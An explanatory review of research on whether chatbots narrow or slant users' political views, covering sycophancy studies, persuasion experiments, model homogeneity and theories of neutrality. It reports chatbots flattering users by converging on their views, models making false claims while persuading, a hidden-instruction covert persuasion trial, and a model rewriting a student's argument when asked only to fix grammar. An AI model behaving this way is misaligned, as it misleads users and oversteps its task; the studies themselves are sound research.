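A chatbot can infer little about a user from a single question. So Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, hold whole conversations with GPT-4o and Grok while playing one of five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. DeepSeek argued about immigration, elections and vaccines but never stated its character's ideology. The researchers then asked the chatbot factual questions in the same session, worded identically for all five characters.

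According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. One of the measures behind the convergence figure is lenient, because the role-player itself judged whether it had persuaded the chatbot. Many of the views were also mild enough that a fair-minded listener could accept both sides'. For example, the populist held that questioning elections is a legitimate democratic act, and the mainstream liberal held that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, so a chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

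The factual questions are better evidence. When asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT flatly denied it in more than 85% of conversations with centrists and liberals, but in only 60% to 70% of those with the populist on the right. In the other conversations, it typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to almost everyone, and its explanation of the causes of global warming did not vary with the user's politics.

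Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates an upper limit, because the role-player expressed its politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also examined 7,674 political conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT to see whether something similar happens in ordinary use. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). For each one-point increase in the user's score, ChatGPT's score was 0.32 points higher.

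This shows that ChatGPT picks up its users' vocabulary, which is not quite the same as agreeing with them. Someone answering a question about "illegal immigrants" will often repeat the phrase while disputing the questioner's claim. The link was also stronger (0.42) when the researchers compared different conversations by the same person. ChatGPT was evidently responding to the wording of each conversation rather than to a fixed picture of the user, so a user could leave this kind of bubble immediately by rephrasing the question.

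### Models that agree more with the left

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* that users on the left and right win models' agreement at different rates, which would not happen if models simply mirrored whoever was speaking. The team had models respond to debaters in 5,376 debates from Debate.org, a website where people argued over political propositions. It also ran nearly 150,000 conversations with artificial users, whose politics and arguments it could control.

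When artificial users argued freely, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users 82% of the time by the fifth turn, compared with 37% for right-wing users and 19% for the radical right. Some of that gap arises because the models already favoured left-wing positions, so the researchers made every type of user argue for both sides of each proposition. Even when users defended a conservative position, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users 37% of the time and those of radical right-wing users 11%. After statistical adjustment, the models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than those of right-wing users defending the same position.

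These users still differed in their reasons. Someone on the left might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and someone on the right because the state is overreaching. The result therefore shows that the models accepted left-wing reasons more readily, but it does not show that they treated people differently for being on the right. The same order appeared when both debaters took part in one conversation, which counts against the idea that the models were only adjusting their answers to please the current speaker.

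Such a model would mostly agree with a left-wing user and keep criticising a right-wing user's views, so at most the left-wing user would be in a bubble. It did become more accepting of both users' views over the five turns, but the gap between them remained large. One small model stopped favouring left-wing users after further training on text from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Musk's xAI, while a copy trained on matching Wikipedia articles still favoured them.

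All four models were open ones from the Qwen and Llama families, so ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently. The results probably also differ from Fu and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Fu and colleagues asked for a commentary written for a particular kind of user, which encourages tailoring, while in a debate the model has to judge an argument.

### Whether agreeable answers change what people believe

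Users can also narrow what they read by asking one-sided questions. In an early experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 people look up a controversial topic, such as universal health care or student debt, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot that searched for them, with both systems drawing on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Those using the chatbot asked more one-sided questions. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that favoured the user's existing view made the questions even more one-sided.

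The documents in the first experiment were balanced and the chatbot had no profile of its users, so the narrowing came from the users' questions, and turning memory off would not prevent it. People tend to type a few keywords into a search box, such as "universal health care cost", but to ask a chatbot a full question, such as "Why would universal health care be too expensive?", which already contains a conclusion.

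Helpful answers to such questions can raise a user's confidence without teaching them anything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a set of numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers". If a chatbot offers 8, 10 and 12 as another example, its answer is correct but also fits the guess, so the user doesn't discover the mistake. An ordinary GPT model, with no instruction to flatter, raised participants' confidence by an average of 5.4 points. Its effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot told to confirm the user's guess. People who were given random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guess. Someone who asks only for evidence that immigration lowers wages is in a similar position to the puzzle's chatbot users, although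 political questions have no such clear right answer.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots' effect on political opinions directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Brief conversations with a chatbot told to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot told to disagree had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased. This is the closest evidence that tailored answers can push people's opinions further apart. Outside politics, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people in which a chatbot that took the user's side in a personal quarrel changed how the user judged the quarrel.

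The chatbots in such experiments can be much more sycophantic than those people usually use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that its own deliberately agreeable chatbots were more sycophantic than every ordinary model in its comparison. It also found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. An experiment with an extreme chatbot can show that agreement can change people's minds, but not that a shift of 0.10 standard deviations does so. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use memory or not for several months and measure their opinions before and after.

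A chatbot that disagrees with its user doesn't reliably undo the effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that argued from political values changed the attitudes of some of the 336 participants, mostly those with moderate views. Participants with more extreme views sometimes held more firmly to them when the chatbot contradicted them, but this observation comes from reading the conversations and still needs a proper test.

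A chatbot's ability to adopt a viewpoint can narrow the range of views a user hears, but it can also introduce them to the other side. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked for five minutes either with a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party or with one debating whether cats are better than dogs. The first group was told to learn how their opponents think about immigration, and the conversation reduced hostility between the parties.

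*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, finds that knowing an adviser flatters its users protects them only partly. It models an adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its advice makes the user feel. Naive users mistake the flattery for information, so their politics distort their factual beliefs. Sophisticated users expect the slant and correct for it, but they still learn less because the adviser's messages also respond less to the facts, and no correction can recover the missing information.

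### What experiments on social media feeds suggest

Researchers had a similar argument about social media for more than a decade. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers, which people often confuse. In a filter bubble, a term coined by the activist Eli Pariser, software leaves out opposing views, usually without anybody intending it. In an echo chamber, a group of users actively excludes and discredits outsiders. Contrary evidence can burst a filter bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, so the remedy depends on which one users are in.

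In 2023, academics working with Meta published experiments that changed what Facebook users saw around the 2020 presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in their sample. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes showed no detectable change on any of eight measures, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. Users spent much less time on the platform, but three months later they were no less polarised.

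These results give reason to doubt that seeing a narrower or wider range of information soon changes beliefs, but they don't show that feeds are harmless. The experiments lasted a few months, during an unusually intense campaign, and involved adults whose views had formed long before. In a later experiment on X by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), spending ten days seeing fewer or more posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents moved people's feelings about the other party by around two points on a 100-point scale. The tone of posts may matter more than which side they come from.

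Chatbots differ from Facebook feeds in several ways, and some of these differences could make a slanted answer more influential than a slanted feed. Politics is a small part of most Facebook feeds, and people scroll past much of it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tariff will probably read the answer. A feed also shows who wrote each post, so a user can recognise a partisan source, while a chatbot combines its sources into one confidently worded text.

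Yet much of the force of an echo chamber comes from friends and strangers who reward loyalty and mock outsiders, and a private conversation with a chatbot has no such audience. A user can also ask for the best argument on the other side and get it in seconds, which no feed offers. The Facebook experiments changed which of other people's posts users saw, whereas a personalised chatbot changes the text itself. There is no reason to expect the same effect from both, so the Facebook results cannot settle the question for chatbots.

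### Choosing a chatbot that shares one's politics

People could also get different information without personalisation, by using different chatbots. Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Local politics made a small difference. In heavily Democratic districts, Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 cases, and in heavily Republican ones, GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67.

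The effect of memory in the Princeton audit looks tiny next to these figures, but the figures come from a test that forbade hedging, which most people don't do when they use a chatbot. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The audit supports the company on this point, since ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. Forcing a choice turns even a slight preference into a vote, so the test shows which way each model leans but exaggerates how far apart their ordinary answers are.

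The sources behind the answers may matter more to an ordinary user. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Someone who relied on Grok for the midterms could have seen different facts from someone who relied on ChatGPT, even if neither chatbot had any information about its user.

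However, people who choose a chatbot for its political reputation may not get the answers they expect. In the tests described earlier, even Arya, Gab's conservative chatbot, often gave only left-leaning arguments, and Americans rated Grok among the most left-leaning models.

The choice can still affect whom they believe. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had first warned them that it was biased against their side. Somebody who moves to Grok after hearing that ChatGPT is biased may therefore later dismiss a correct answer from ChatGPT. That is closer to an echo chamber than to a filter bubble, because the user has learned to distrust ChatGPT, and seeing its answers will not be enough to restore that trust.

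Sorting is easier to detect and avoid than hidden personalisation because all users of a chatbot get the same default slant. An outsider can measure that slant with a few hundred questions, and a user who dislikes it can switch. But people also choose a chatbot because it is free, it came with their phone or their employer pays for it, and someone who chose Grok to write code did not choose it for its answers about the midterms. Convovo's test shows how far apart two chatbots' recommendations can be, but the size of any resulting bubble depends on who uses each one for politics and whether they also use other sources.

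## What happens when everyone uses the same model

If everyone used one standard model, two neighbours would no longer get different facts from different chatbots. But any slant in that model would reach both of them, and people who take their arguments and phrases from the same model may start to sound alike.

Shifting the average opinion and narrowing the range of opinions are separate effects. Suppose five residents of a town rate their support for stricter immigration limits at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. A slanted model might move them to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which raises the average by a point and leaves the spread unchanged. A balanced model might move them to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which leaves the average at 5 and halves the range. Removing a model's slant therefore doesn't prevent narrowing, and could add to it if the model learns to give every user the same careful overview.

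*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more varied chatbots, warns of "manufactured consensus" and lists political bias and sycophancy among the causes. Bias fits as a cause, but sycophancy fits less well, because a chatbot that agrees with everybody leaves people's disagreements unchanged or deepens them.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to change people's minds. In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful, keep to facts and tailor its case to each person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

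Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, and few people changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because most people had already made up their minds about Trump.

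Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test on policy. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no such conversation, those who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points out of 100 towards its position. The figure was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven newer models changed attitudes on two issues more than standard campaign advertisements did.

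A standard model could persuade people almost as well as one tuned to each user. Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the participant added only 0.4 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect, which was 8.5 points without it. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Because everyone shares the standard model, a single update could change its influence on all of them. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect.

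Models persuaded people best with factual claims, but some of those claims were false. Telling models to supply plenty of information raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

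Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and experiments of this kind pay people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota.

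After four weeks of getting used to the model, one group kept using the ordinary version for eight more weeks. Another group got a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A third group used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

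The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden instruction by 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

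Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. But even among people who had at least one persuasive conversation because of the instruction, the estimated shift was only 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets evidently persuades people much less than a conversation about the policy itself.

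The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it but often weeks after a hidden mention. If the open conversation's effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as it did in Britain, 0.36 would become about 0.14, still twice the effect on people who received the hidden arguments.

Users also rated the persuasive version as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company could have its model raise a favoured subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and this soon became national news.

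These results apply to a company that slips a policy into conversations about other subjects. A slant in a standard model matters most when the user has asked about the subject. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either spoke positively about it or weighed its pros and cons. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

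Political conversations are a small share of the total. According to an Anthropic count cited by Velez and colleagues, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Few of these conversations are debates. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A model's slant would therefore reach people mostly through explanations and drafts.

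### Slant without an instruction to persuade

A model can favour one side without trying to persuade anyone. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested this with 299 Democrats and Republicans. They instructed GPT-3.5 to respond as a liberal or a conservative, or left it neutral, without telling participants that the model might be biased. Each participant played a mayor dividing a budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could revise the plan after discussing it with the model.

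Democrats who talked to the conservative version took 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave 5.5% more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave 5.0% more to education and took 6.6% away from public safety. Only 54% of the people who used a slanted version recognised that it was biased, and those who did changed their plans about as much as those who didn't. But people weren't randomly assigned to recognise the bias, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, randomly assigned warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive.

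Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and their instructions specified a position on particular subjects, so the slant was probably stronger than an ordinary chatbot's. The neutral version moved members of both parties in the liberal direction on two obscure subjects that liberals tend to support, apartment building and a wildlife law from 1900. The model may have had an unintended left-leaning slant, or people may simply be more likely to support a wildlife law once they learn what it does.

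*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of ordinary models. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute, had 1,147 people in Britain research subjects such as immigration and climate change, using either an unmodified chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Both groups came to agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The estimated shift was 0.23, and the difference between the groups was 0.02 (plausible range −0.12 to 0.16).

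These chatbots did not detectably move people further left than a search engine did, although a modest difference in either direction remains possible. The result doesn't show that the chatbots were neutral. Both groups may have encountered the same slant, or some of the facts they found may have supported progressive positions.

### One slanted model or ten

Even a small effect can matter if it points the same way for everyone. Suppose a million people vote on stricter immigration limits, and a slanted chatbot changes the vote of one user in a hundred. If everybody uses the same chatbot, 10,000 people switch to the same side.

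Now suppose they use ten chatbots with 100,000 users each, and six of the chatbots favour stricter limits while four oppose them. Then 6,000 people switch to supporting stricter limits and 4,000 switch to opposing them, a net change of 2,000. Most of the error cancels in the total, but a slant has still misled 10,000 people.

How much cancels depends on whether the slants are independent. If each chatbot is equally likely to lean either way, and ρ is the correlation between any two chatbots' slants, then the typical net change (its root mean square) with *n* equally popular chatbots is

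net change = 10,000 × √( ρ + (1 − ρ) / n )

| Correlation between slants | One chatbot | Ten chatbots | A hundred chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 7,400 | 7,100 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 9,100 | 9,000 |
| 1 (identical) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between chatbots, going from ten to a hundred barely reduces the typical net change. Unequal popularity also reduces the benefit of having many chatbots. If one of ten independent chatbots has half the users and the others share the rest equally, the typical net change is about 5,300, compared with 3,200 when all ten are equally popular.

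The formula also assumes that the slants average out to zero. Most of the tests found that large models lean left on American questions, and averaging does not remove a lean that all the models share. Models can also share factual errors. Most gave the outdated Arizona ballot deadline mentioned earlier, so checking a second chatbot might not have exposed the mistake. However, Grok and GPT made opposite picks in most midterm races, which shows that their slants differ considerably.

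### How similar different models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, warn that a group of models may bring little variety if their training overlaps. They sent 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, repeating each request 50 times per model. They converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists to score how similar the responses were. A score near 1 means two texts are nearly the same. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

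When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

These scores are less alarming than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two responses to one request share a subject and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. However,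 nobody gave the same requests to people, so we don't know whether fifty people would also write about rivers.

Still, in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 newer responses about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, so the models can produce other ideas but don't by default. Jiang and colleagues' scores can't supply the value of ρ in the formula above, because most of their requests involved creative writing and similar phrasing doesn't imply a similar political slant.

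### Whether people's own writing becomes more alike

A newspaper can tell its readers what to think about, but a chatbot can also write their letters. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They allowed 55 of them to use GPT-4o mini however they liked and gave the other 45 no AI. About half of those with access used it lightly, for instance to look things up, and their essays resembled the unaided ones. The other 27 had it generate much of the text. Neutral essays, which took no side, were 68.9% more common among these heavy users than in the group without AI. (A rise from 20% to about 34% would be an increase of that size.)

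This is weak evidence about political opinion. The question wasn't political, each person wrote only one essay, and participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Someone with no firm view about money may be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to rely heavily on a chatbot. The heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone, so they may have little reason to change their habits.

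A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection. They had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays from 2021, for or against self-driving cars, using the expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes in much the same direction and tended to make the essays more favourable to the cars. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

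In this case the range narrowed and also shifted in one direction, even though the models came from three companies. Part of the shift is probably stylistic, because the models also removed personal pronouns and wrote more formally. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Less is lost if a thousand letters to a council share a polished style than if they all express the same opinion.

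Other experiments found differing amounts of similarity. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) compared essays by people who wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with the preference-trained InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were the most alike, which fits the earlier arithmetic on preference training. But in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), comments that people wrote with a model overlapped no more than comments they wrote alone. Participants accepted most of the suggestions but edited them, making them less positive and a little ruder.

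### Shared sources before chatbots, and what people learn

People relied on the same sources long before chatbots, and some of those sources had a strong slant. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News's arrival in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. In the four weeks before Britain's 2024 election, 54% of adults in a survey by Luettgau and colleagues got political information from television and 9% from chatbots. The finding that chatbots and search engines moved people equally far supports the view that a standard model is one more shared source.

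The comparison with Fox is limited because Fox competes with other channels and most viewers know its politics, whereas nearly half of Fisher and colleagues' participants failed to recognise a slant the researchers had added. Language models also redraft what their users write, which television doesn't do. The reply is therefore a better answer to the worry about persuasion than to the worry about narrowing.

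A shared source can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In Luettgau and colleagues' experiment, people who researched a subject with a chatbot became more likely to believe true statements about it and less likely to believe false ones, to almost the same extent as people who used a search engine. They also took about two minutes less on a twenty-minute task. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found similar results on American crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help, but mostly no more than Google users.

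Luettgau and colleagues report similar gains in knowledge when they told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. But each persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts towards true beliefs in some participants and towards false ones in others could have cancelled out in the average.

In an experiment with California voters around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a conventional digital voter guide with BallotBot, a chatbot that had access to the official guide to the state's ballot measures. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. These gains may not carry over to voters who ask ChatGPT the same questions, because a general chatbot does not rely on a single official text.

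## What neutrality and pluralism require of a model

A shared model can teach people accurate facts and still favour one side in what it emphasises. Developers usually promise to prevent this by making the model neutral or by having it represent many views (pluralism). Neutrality and pluralism each have several meanings, and a model can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

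Most of the philosophical debate concerns governments. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A government is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine (a person's general view of morality and the good life) over another. It is neutral in effect if it never makes people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another. As Dai and Xiao (2025) explain in *Embracing Contradiction*, Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which beliefs spread.

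The distinction also applies to the town debate on immigration. Suppose the woman arguing for stricter limits can't afford a speechwriter and her opponent can. A chatbot that writes equally good speeches for both is neutral in aim, but it helps her more, because her opponent would have had a good speech anyway. If the chatbot refuses both requests, her opponent keeps the advantage.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz discussed problems of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz argues that both helping and not helping can be neutral or non-neutral, and that we cannot achieve or even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good. Yet Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" to argue that AI developers should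 try to approximate it.

Both claims can be true if how neutral a model is depends on the measure chosen. Helping both speakers is more neutral than refusing both when measured by the quality of the two speeches, but less neutral when measured by how much each speaker gains from the chatbot. A developer can therefore get closer to neutrality by a stated measure, but can't claim to get closer to neutrality in general.

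Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is impossible because it favours values such as tolerance and civility. They are right that it favours those values, so no model can be neutral between tolerant and intolerant views. But valuing tolerance doesn't determine how strict immigration limits should be, so a model built to favour tolerance can still treat the two debaters alike.

They also argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since a moderate view is also a position. This is a good objection to a model that always recommends the middle option. It is a weaker objection to a model that writes equally good speeches for either side and recommends nothing, although somebody still has to decide which sides get speeches.

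Fisher and colleagues are less convincing when they say that nobody can verify neutrality because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Experiments can estimate a chatbot's effect on opinions, and system prompts show some of a company's intentions. Fisher and colleagues also call neutrality technically impossible at present, partly because a model picks its words by probability. A model that leaned left in half of its answers and right in the other half would be neutral on average, but anyone who asked only once would get a slanted answer.

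They concede that neutrality of justification may be possible. It requires that the reasons for a rule not assume that one view of the good life is better than others. For example, a company might justify equal help by saying that people should make up their own minds, rather than by saying that moderate policies are best. Supporters and opponents of stricter immigration limits could both accept that reason, although someone who thinks that people should defer to religious authority may reject it. A neutral justification doesn't guarantee neutral answers, because a company can adopt a rule for impartial reasons and then train a model that applies it unevenly.

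The arguments that neutrality is impossible are convincing for neutrality of effect and neutrality among all possible views, but much weaker for equal treatment of two named sides. The federal purchasing rule against intentionally building partisan judgements into a model concerns aim, so these arguments don't show that it is impossible to follow. Rawls and Raz were also writing about states, which are harder to leave than a chatbot, so a company probably has a weaker duty to be neutral than a government does, unless its model is the only one that most people use.

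### Eight partial forms of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. In the table, M(x) is the model's response to a request x, y* is the answer the user wanted, and k is a minimum that somebody has to choose. K and L are two sets of information about the user or the setting.

| Level | Form | What happens | Formula | What it lacks |
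|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines | M(x) = ∅ | Usefulness, control |
| One answer | Avoidance (evasion) | The model gives related information but no answer | distance(M(x), y*) > k | Clarity, control |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer carries a label describing its slant | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | Safety, fairness |
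| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers everyone alike | M(x; K) ≈ M(x; L) | Control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | A user with leaning j gets a model with leaning j | user Uⱼ gets Mⱼ | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes a description of the model's slant | Mᵢ with B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants coexist | variance of M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x) > k | Safety, clarity |

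The last column contains the researchers' own judgements, although Dai and Xiao describe these trade-offs as results of a test. Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, Fisher and colleagues rate avoidance as fair but point out that it can introduce a slant. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools, a reply that schools currently get 30% may look like an endorsement of that figure.

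For system transparency, they suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's slant on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy. Each country and language would have its own label, which would suit a model whose slant changes with the language of the prompt. But they don't say who should write the labels, and labeling a model's slant doesn't remove it.

The formula for diversity is too lenient, because models can differ a lot and still all lean left. Even a well-balanced set of models would help only people who consulted more than one or knew which slant they were choosing.

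Fisher and colleagues tested only the forms that concern a single answer. They gave several models harmful requests and questions about voting, human rights, political opinions and conspiracy theories. On political opinions, GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8% of its answers and Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o answered 88.6% of the voting questions directly, as the researchers wanted. But GPT-4o also labelled the responses, and two people who checked 15 responses per dataset reached only 75% agreement. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which model was best, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

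### Answering everyone alike or mirroring each user

Uniform neutrality requires a model to give every user the same kind of answer. For example, users in liberal and conservative states should get equally useful answers about where to register to vote. Fisher and colleagues say it also requires similar treatment of similar subjects, such as Trump and Obama. A model could meet the first requirement without the second by telling every user to vote for the same party.

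Reflective neutrality means mirroring the user's outlook. The name comes from a therapy technique in which the therapist repeats a patient's thought to stay neutral and aid understanding. The comparison is poor because repeating a thought adds no evidence for it, while a chatbot that mirrors someone's politics will usually supply new arguments.

Suppose a score of −2 means that an answer strongly favours the left and +2 that it strongly favours the right. A uniform model that scores −1 for everybody is consistent but slanted. A reflective model gives left-wing users answers at −2 and right-wing users answers at +2. If the two groups are equally large, the average is 0, although nobody has received a balanced answer. If 60% of users are on the left, the average is

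0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 2 = −0.4

The average then depends on who uses the model. Reflective neutrality treats users equally only in that each hears their own side.

Fisher and colleagues say that uniform neutrality sacrifices the user's control, since it ignores personal information that could make an answer more useful. Users lose less control than this suggests, because a uniform model still follows instructions. But it doesn't adapt answers to users unless they ask, which could be a real loss for someone who wants candidates matched to their priorities without having to list those priorities again.

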